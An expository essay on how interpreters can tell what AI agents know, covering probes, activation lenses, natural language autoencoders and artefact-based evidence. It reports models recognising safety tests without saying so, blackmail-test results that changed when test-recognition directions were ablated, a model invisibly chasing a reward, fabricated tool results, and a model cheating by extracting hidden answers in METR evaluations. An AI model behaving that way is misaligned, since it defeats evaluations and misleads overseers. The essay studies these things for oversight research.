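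Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and sets off for 53rd Street. Most people who know the address believe that the museum is on 53rd Street even while they are thinking about something else. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto does too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for other people. He always has it with him, finds things in it easily and trusts what he finds. They were less sure whether he must also have accepted the information himself in the past.

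These conditions help with three ways a note can mislead an interpreter. Suppose the agent's file contains the sentence "North Bridge is closed".

The note may be out of date. If the city reopens the bridge on Friday and nobody updates the file, the agent still believes the bridge is closed but no longer knows it, because the belief is now false. If the program discounts any traffic note more than three days old, the agent may not even believe the bridge is closed. The interpreter therefore needs the note's date and the program's rule for old notes.

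The agent may never read the note. Suppose the program gives the model only the 20 notes with the highest scores, and the note about the closure ranks 21st. The agent will plan as though it didn't know about the closure, and an interpreter who searched the whole file would wrongly conclude that it did. The interpreter could avoid this mistake by checking a log of what entered the model's context, although a model can also ignore a sentence in its context.

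If the agent trusts its file and plans by it, it believes the note even if someone else wrote it. If Otto had to accept the information himself for it to count as his belief, the same rule would mean that an operator's note is not the agent's belief. That seems too strict, because people believe many things only because someone told them. Whether the agent *knows* about the closure does depend on who wrote the note. If a prankster added the sentence on Sunday and the city happened to close the bridge on Monday, the agent's belief is true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge.

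Notes are useful to an interpreter because anyone with access can edit them. The engineer can change "closed" to "open", run the agent again from the same point and see whether the route changes. If it doesn't, the detour didn't depend on that sentence alone.

### Training and testing a probe

Most of what a language model computes never reaches a file of notes. It exists only as activations, several thousand of them at each layer of a large model for every piece of text. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe. To build one that detects whether a model represents a bridge as closed, an engineer could do the following:

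1. Collect 2,000 short passages about bridges, and label each one "closed" or "open".
2. Run the model on every passage and save its activations at one layer, at the last word.
3. Use most of the examples to find weights *w* and a constant *b* that make *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) as close as possible to the labels. Here *h* is the activation, *w*·*h* is a weighted sum of its numbers, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1.
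4. Test the probe on the passages left over.

If the probe is right 95% of the time on new passages, the activations contain something that correlates with closure, but it may not be closure itself. If most of the closed bridges in the collection had tolls, the probe could have learned to detect tolls, and a test on passages from the same collection would not reveal this. The engineer needs to test the probe on passages about closed bridges without tolls and open bridges with tolls.

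A probe may also have learned the answers itself, even if the model hasn't. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes labelled words by part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

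They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. At one layer, a probe that used a weighted sum scored about 97% on parts of speech and 71% on the control task's random labels. A probe that was a small neural network also scored about 97% on parts of speech, but it scored 93% on the random labels. Because the second probe can memorise arbitrary labels so well, the first one's success is better evidence about ELMo. However, simple probes can miss information that the model can use, like the two stored bits that reveal a closure only when something compares them.

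### Searching for truth without labels

A probe for truth needs examples that somebody has already labelled true or false. That is a problem if the model knows things that its interpreters don't. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and looked for a weighted sum of activations that behaved as truth should. If *p*(yes) and *p*(no) are the probe's probabilities that each statement is true, the probe tries to minimise

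(*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no)))² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))².

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second penalises one that doesn't clearly favour either answer. A probe that gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both scores 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

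Other properties besides truth flip when a statement is negated, such as whether most people would agree with it or whether it is likely to appear on the internet. A probe for any of these could get a perfect score. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that a probe could satisfy the method's formula and still do little better than guessing at which statements were true. They also tested probes trained on labelled statements, which worked well on statements like those in their training data but often failed when the researchers inserted a "not". A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true but fails to classify "Paris is not in France" as false is probably detecting something other than truth.

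Herrmann and Levinstein went on to ask what a probe would have to find before anyone should call it a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four requirements, all of which come in degrees:

| Standard | What it requires | A test in the bridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on subjects where the model should be well informed | It marks bridges as closed when the agent has read a reliable notice |
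| Coherence | Its values fit together logically | A high value for "closed" comes with a low value for "not closed" |
| Uniformity | It works the same way across different subjects | The same weighted sum picks out truths about bridges, roads and parcels |
| Use | The model relies on it when it produces its output | Changing it changes the route |

Accuracy is required, even though beliefs can be false, because an interpreter needs some cases where it is fairly clear what the model believes. The obvious cases are subjects that the model has good information about. Once a representation has proved accurate on those subjects, the interpreter can use it to find false beliefs elsewhere. Ordinary probing does not test the standard of use, which requires that the model use the representation.

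### Facts a model encodes but does not state

Probes can also keep us from crediting a model with too little knowledge. In *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues compared the answers of three small open models with the information in their activations. They asked about plain facts, such as which company makes a certain product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another model mark them right or wrong.

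One study measured knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which a scoring method scored the right answer higher. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs. If the model's output probabilities are higher for the right answer in three of the pairs, its external knowledge is 0.5. If a probe on its activations scores the right answer higher in all six, its internal knowledge is 1. On average, the internal score was 40% higher than the best external one, though the gap varied a good deal between models. In some cases the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

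The probe was a simple weighted sum trained on other questions, so it could not have memorised these answers. It could have learned what right answers to such questions tend to look like, for example that they are often well-known companies. The result also concerns recognition rather than recall. A model that can only pick out the right answer from a set of options is like a student who can pass a multiple-choice test but not a written one. Most people would say that such a student knows something, but perhaps not that they know the answer as someone who can recall it does.

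### Words a model is disposed to say

A probe can detect only what its builder chose to look for. Several newer decoders produce words, so an interpreter can also find things they didn't think to look for. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduced one of these decoders, the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

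To build the lens, the researchers ran a model on 1,000 passages. They calculated how a tiny change to the activation at a given layer ℓ would alter the final layer's activations, both at that point in the text and at every later point. Averaging the results gives a table of numbers, J_ℓ. For a new activation *h*, the lens then computes

lens(*h*) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ *h*)),

where norm rescales the activation, W is the model's own table for converting its final activation into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, rather than what it happens to lead to in one passage.

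When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether the model was using this representation, the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in its activations, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. The swap exchanges an activation's values in the two directions, so a value of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" would become 1 and 5, and changes nothing else. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These results are much more direct evidence of use than a probe's accuracy is.

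The swaps also show why a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses what the probe detects. The researchers built another kind of probe for the unstated steps by averaging activations from many prompts that implied the same step. They split each probe into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The lens's part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variation, but swapping it redirected the model's answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder redirected it in 28%, or 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the part the lens reads. An accurate probe could therefore mostly read the remainder and detect something the model hardly relies on for that task.

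What a model uses also depends on its task. When it read a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made it report that the passage was in French, and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when the researchers asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke its lines at about the right length without any number appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The model evidently had information about line length while breaking lines, though someone relying on the lens would have concluded that it didn't. The information was in a form closer to knowing how to wrap a line than to knowing that the line has 46 characters.

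The paper's larger claim is that the lens reads something like a "global workspace", a small store of information that many processes in the model can draw on. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens has found something significant but warns that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the fact. The swaps are useful to an interpreter whether or not the comparison with human minds is sound.

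The lens names only single words or parts of words. For the concept of a black hole, it may list only "black". Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use these words and fragments to generate candidate phrases, then score each phrase by how well its activation matches the one they are reading. In tests on five models, their method put the right phrase among its top ten results 37% of the time with the Jacobian lens and 55% with another lens, compared with 22% for an earlier method. Most failures happened because the method had not generated the right phrase as a candidate. When the researchers supplied it, the method ranked it in the top ten at least 80% of the time.

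One example is a puzzle whose statements contradict each other. The model answered that Noor was the youngest, as it did for a consistent version of the puzzle. But on the contradictory version, the method found the phrase "contradiction between the statements". The model had apparently registered the conflict and answered anyway, so someone who saw only its answer would have attributed too little knowledge to it.

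### Descriptions of activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who gave activation oracles their name in 2025, train them on cases where the researchers already know the answer, such as a conversation whose instructions specify what the assistant will talk about. An engineer could ask an oracle whether the delivery agent thinks the bridge is closed.

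However, the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that small changes in wording could shift the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one invented an explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles learned from a single narrow set of questions, so others may do better.

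The main subject of that paper is a method that asks no question at all. A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a short description, *z*. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to work out the original activation. Training makes the average squared error,

‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖²,

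as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by comparing its attempts with the real activations. The verbaliser tries out several descriptions, and training reinforces the ones that lead to better reconstructions. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

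This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some of them turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries of the text before each activation, written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meanings.

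There is good evidence that the verbaliser responds to the activation it receives. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies, such as "Germany" minus "Berlin" plus "Paris", which should give something like "France". At the best position for reading the activations, 80–87% of the descriptions named the word that completed the analogy, and hardly any mentioned the subtracted word. They also studied models trained to keep a word secret. They recovered the word for most of these models by subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's and describing the difference.

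Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran swap experiments too. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme about a carrot, the description of its activation at the line break suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, put both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then produced a suitably altered rhyme about half the time. In another test, the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made it choose odd numbers much more often. The second experiment is more convincing because the edited words don't name the answer, although the model's behaviour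 in this test was sensitive to small details of the set-up.

Descriptions often contain false details. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model was reading. The researchers found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. An engineer who finds one mention of a closed bridge should therefore read the descriptions on either side of it before concluding anything.

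### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Developers most want these tools for things a model might know without saying so, such as that it is in a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random points from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had another model check the 50 descriptions for signs of test recognition. If even one description showed them, the whole response counted. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the results:

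| Setting | Responses with signs of test recognition |
|---|---|
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never said that it suspected a test. The measure exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. As expected, the measure generally fell when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, rose when they pushed the model's activations towards those associated with being told about a test, and fell when they pushed the activations away from them.

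The percentages are useful for comparison but don't measure how strongly a model suspects anything. They also depend on checking 50 points in each response. If one description in 1,000 were flagged by mistake, about 5% of responses would count as showing recognition even if the model never suspected anything. The measure can also miss cases. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure found recognition less often than the model stated it outright, probably because 50 points are a small sample of a response thousands of words long.

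The Jacobian lens adds evidence about whether a model uses the information it holds. In a blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens output while the model was still reading the scenario. The researchers then removed the directions for these and similar words from the model's activations. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 to 13 in 180. Whatever those directions represent therefore affected what the model did. But the model still declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds, so what they represent was not the main reason for its good behaviour.

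### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstructor can succeed whenever a description picks out the right activation, even if the description is wrong about what the activation does. An accurate reconstruction therefore may not show that the description is true. Suppose the verbaliser writes, "The agent is considering North Bridge, and will avoid it because the city has closed it." The first half may be enough to locate the activation. If the real reason is the toll, the second half is false, but the error may barely affect the reconstruction, in which case training would do almost nothing to correct it.

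Šekrst and Geld apply the same reasoning to test recognition. The experiments show that something in the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but a state that represented only a benchmark's formatting or a prompt's artificial tone would differ in the same way. They are similarly cautious about the reward experiment, which shows that the state affects the choice of number. The state could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about what will happen. This matters for attributing knowledge because "North Bridge is closed" could be prominent in an agent's activations when it believes the sentence, when it is reading a customer's false claim, or when it is only wondering whether the bridge is closed.

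They are right about the reconstruction score, but this weakens the paper's conclusions less because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not rely on the score alone. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge such checks, but point out that they are hardest to make where the tool matters most; for example, nobody has an independent record of whether a production model is deceiving its developers. They recommend reporting what a description identifies separately from any claim about the activation's role, and treating that claim as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by changing the activation. In the bridge case, that would mean editing "closed"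 to "open" in the description, steering the agent with the difference, and seeing whether it still takes the detour.

### What a single layer leaves out

A natural language autoencoder normally reads only one layer of a model, so the absence of a fact from its descriptions is weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained one on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and used it on versions of the model that had learned to keep a word secret. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", the autoencoder recovered the secret more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24. Giving the verbaliser, the part that writes the descriptions, activations from 28 layers at once made it better at finding these words, and it did about as well or better on the other tests.

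They also looked for things that Qwen could not report when asked: the age of a blog's author, the period in which someone wrote a passage of prose, and the native language of a student writing in English. They worded each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. Anyone who only asked the model would have underestimated what its activations contained. It is less clear that Qwen *knew* a student's native language, because the verbaliser is a trained copy of Qwen and may have done some of the inferring. The test also did not show that Qwen used the information.

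In another test, the researchers gave Qwen a broken tool for looking up a fact and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". The researchers knew independently of these descriptions that the result was invented, and the same check wrongly flagged only about 1% of honest transcripts. This is better evidence than most that a model can register its own fabrication, though it doesn't establish an intention to deceive.

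Two of their other findings support Šekrst and Geld's doubts. All the evaluations improved early in training, but with further training the descriptions became less informative about how Qwen solved mathematical problems and about when a passage was written, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Nothing the researchers changed made the descriptions better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, an engineer who wants to know whether the agent would still avoid North Bridge without the city's notice can't expect to learn this from its activations, and will have to remove the notice and run the agent again.

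Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders when it audits models before deployment, and did so for Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Before fully trusting what the descriptions suggest, its researchers try to confirm it with independent methods. Describing a single activation takes so much computing that Anthropic considers it impractical to read every word of a long transcript this way, or to monitor a model on a large scale during training.

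## Inferring knowledge from what an agent produces

Most people who rely on an AI system see its products but never its activations, and they often infer what it knows from those products. If a program sorts lists correctly, its author presumably knew how to sort lists, and if a proof is valid, its author presumably knew that the theorem was true. This inference assumes that nobody could have made the product without the knowledge it contains.

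This assumption is safer when the agent would be unlikely to make the same thing without the knowledge. Suppose the dispatcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the delivery agent has heard about Monday's closure. If it has, its map will leave out North Bridge 99% of the time. If it hasn't, the map will still leave out the bridge 90% of the time, because of the toll. Seeing a map without the bridge should therefore raise the dispatcher's estimate only to 52%, since 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90) = 0.52.

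A message to the drivers that engineers will be repairing the eastern pier until 14 May would be much better evidence. If an agent that had read the city's notice would include this detail half the time, and one that hadn't would invent it once in 10,000 times, the estimate rises above 99.9%. But the detail is evidence only if the agent supplied it. If a program pasted the city's notice into the message, the agent may never have read it.

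### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagines an extreme example of a machine that produces intelligent work without the knowledge it seems to require. The machine can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. A large team of programmers first lists every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps choosing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

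Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. The argument works for knowledge too. If the machine types out a proof of Pythagoras' theorem, one of the programmers knew the proof, but the machine only matched sentences. An interpreter who considered only its behaviour could not tell that this was how it produced the proof.

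One objection is that people build every machine, so this reasoning would credit all machine intelligence to programmers. Block replied that a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do even though their parents brought them up. The table is different because its programmers thought of each line in advance, including any good pun the machine makes.

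Another objection is that nobody could build the table. Block estimated roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block needed the machine only to be logically possible, because the argument was against a definition of intelligence. But the size of the table matters to someone interpreting a real system. A language model can't have stored answers to every question, but it may well have stored answers to the ones an interpreter happens to ask.

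Block also described a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The brilliant play each grandmaster faces comes from the other grandmaster, not from Jones. Unlike the table, this trick needs no storage, only access to someone who has the knowledge.

### Copying, tools and teams of agents

Language models sometimes produce answers they have stored. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in public software. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes an audit of the test that OpenAI published in February 2026. The audit found that, for certain tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash could do this from a task's ID number alone. A model that can reproduce a fix knows what the fix was, but its correct program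 is not evidence that it could have found the bug. A bug that people discovered after the model's training would be a better test.

A model may also find the answer while it works. When the independent evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated in some attempts by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the length of task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable, but someone who saw only the finished work would have arrived at the largest.

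Using a tool raises the same question about where the knowledge came from, although it isn't cheating. If the delivery agent requests a map from a map service and forwards the file unopened, it is in the same position as Jones. An engineer could test for this by having the service return a map with an obvious mistake, such as a road running along the riverbed. An agent that sends this map to the drivers probably didn't check it, but one that catches the mistake may still know nothing about North Bridge.

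A team of agents can produce an artefact containing information that no single member knows. Suppose one agent reads the city's notices and writes "B7: closed" in a shared file. A second agent knows that B7 is North Bridge and has instructions to delete every listed bridge from the map data, but doesn't know what the list is for. A third draws the map. Together, the first two have what Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge that North Bridge is closed. It may be reasonable to credit the whole team with this knowledge if it reliably redraws the map when a bridge closes or reopens. But a driver who asks the third agent why the bridge is missing won't get a well-founded answer.

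Very long proofs make the question harder still. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude's help. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without a break. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and had "full confidence" in the result. Mathematicians can therefore know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Claude's position is less clear, since a model could have had good grounds for each step as it wrote it without ever understanding the whole proof.

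### Potemkin understanding

An explanation is also an artefact, and teachers often rely on explanations to judge what students know. If a student can define a haiku correctly, we expect the student to recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake, so a single question is enough to expose it.

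They made this idea exact. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions, *S*, such that

if *f* is an interpretation a person might have, and *f* = *f*\* on *S*, then *f* = *f*\* everywhere.

A good exam for people contains a keystone, a set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. But a model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person would. For example, it could pass by defining a haiku perfectly, yet accept any three short lines as one. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding". The exam would still predict how well the model answers similar questions, but not whether it can use the concept.

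To see how often this happens, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They did much worse when they had to use the concepts they had just defined correctly:

| Task | Example | Failure rate | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
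| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers scaled the first rate so that guessing would score 1, which makes it double the share of wrong answers. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

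These results are good evidence that an interpreter could infer less about those models from a correct definition than they could about a person. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the researchers argued from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, and did not report giving people the same tasks. Some failures may also have been mistakes in carrying out the task, since even a poet who understands haikus can miscount syllables.

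### Does the gap between generation and understanding persist?

People usually find it easier to judge a poem than to write one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that this may not hold for AI models, which can generate impressive work without understanding it to the same degree. Its experiments with text and images supported the hypothesis, although the results varied by task.

By 2025, models differed widely in how often they contradicted their own work. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them separately whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with 2% for both DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, another OpenAI model. This consistency didn't amount to understanding, since DeepSeek-R1 still misapplied the concepts it had defined about as often as the other models did.

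More capable models have since replaced all of these, and the evidence about the new ones is mostly anecdotal. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found the proof impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra what one component of the proof achieved, Astra pieced together a reasonable answer from claims scattered through it. This is some evidence that a 2026 model can understand very difficult work, though the proof may not have been Astra's own.

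There is also evidence of a remaining gap. OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, came with a paper and a proof in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, anyone who studied the paper to learn how the Lean proof worked was studying the wrong argument. A model's written reasoning can likewise omit its real reason for an answer. None of this supports a general rule that models can't understand what they generate, so an interpreter has to test the particular model on the particular kind of work.

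### Chess knowledge that grandmasters had missed

An interpreter can also fail to recognise the knowledge in an artefact. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a position in which AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the square a grandmaster would have chosen in the first place. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences, which later allows White to give up the queen and still come out ahead, but an interpreter who doesn't see this could think AlphaZero had wasted a move.

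Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn such ideas. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions associated with particular plans. They kept those that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another AI could learn from examples. They then used these directions to select chess positions as puzzles for four grandmasters. The study had three phases:

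1. Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for the same puzzles.
3. They tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. The first three players had only 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, so together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group that skipped the teaching, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. One player found AlphaZero's move for one concept before the teaching but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle on the same concept afterwards. However, the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because only AlphaZero's own choice counted as correct, and they sometimes mentioned that move in their comments before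 choosing another.

The comments are at least as convincing as the scores. One grandmaster overlooked the bishop manoeuvre but, after seeing the calculations, called it "clever" and explained why the pawn's new position mattered. The idea was already present in AlphaZero's games, but an expert needed help to see it. The researchers also found that strengthening the direction for a known chess theme could improve AlphaZero's play on puzzles about that theme, which suggests that the program uses what such directions represent.

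Mathematicians may be in a similar position with the Navier–Stokes paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". If he is right, the paper contains ideas that its first readers couldn't extract, and their failure is only weak evidence that the model had none.

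### When a paper no longer shows that its authors understand it

During 2026, papers also became unreliable evidence of what their human authors know. Lemire (2026) estimates in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good PhD thesis in mathematics within weeks. OpenAI's October results needed even less human input. Most came from a single prompt, with an average of three hours' computing per solution, according to thezvi (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo told AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the same researchers used to do both the solving and the "verifying and explaining", but AI now looked likely to do most of the solving.

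STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 in response. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee had three worries: too many submissions to discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work. The previous two conferences had each received about 800 submissions, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 or more. It adopted five rules as experiments:

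| Rule | The committee's main reasons |
|---|---|
| Each author may submit at most five papers | To keep the number of submissions manageable |
| Authors must give their names | Authors should stand behind their work, and the committee can avoid conflicts of interest more easily |
| Submissions are public | Authors should submit finished papers, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality |
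| An author must explain the paper in a video | To make sure that the authors understand the result and can present it |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose it | AI can help with research, writing and checking |

STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that every listed author must be human. The rule that deals most directly with understanding is in STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, which require at least one author to appear on screen for 20 to 30 minutes and explain the main ideas, the difficulties and how the paper overcomes them. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever its technical merits.

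In May 2026, arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before peer review, adopted a narrower rule. Authors take full responsibility for everything in a paper, however they produced it, and moderators can ban them for a year if they leave in unchecked AI text (Maruccia, 2026). The rule makes authors answerable for mistakes but does not test whether they understand the work.

A good video is reasonable evidence of understanding because, as Mancoridis and colleagues argue, people who can explain an idea can usually use it. But its author could ask an AI for a script and memorise it. Block similarly argued that someone with a photographic memory could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation by reciting lines that philosophers had supplied. A recording is especially easy to prepare for because nobody can interrupt with a question.

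Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends hiring guidelines that make this kind of preparation harder. A group of theory faculty proposed that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. One method is a "chalk talk", in which the candidate works through the material at a board and the audience can ask questions. A memorised script won't help much, because the candidate would need a prepared answer to every possible question. Fortnow thinks an AI interviewer could also check how well candidates understand their research, but suspects departments would feel uneasy about using one.

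## Questioning the agent

The dispatcher can ask the agent whether North Bridge is closed. For a "yes" to show that the agent knows, the answer must be true and well founded. The agent must also understand the question, have a belief about the bridge, and report that belief, and it must not be saying only what it expects the dispatcher to accept.

An agent with only a toll rule could fail on any of these. It might use "closed" for every bridge on the avoid list, have no view about the bridge at all, or say "yes" because the dispatcher asked, "It's still closed, isn't it?" A dispatcher could also attribute too little knowledge to an agent. An agent that read the city's notice might reply that it can't comment on road conditions, because its developers trained it to leave such questions to the city, and the dispatcher might mistake this for ignorance.

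### Honest answers and truthful answers

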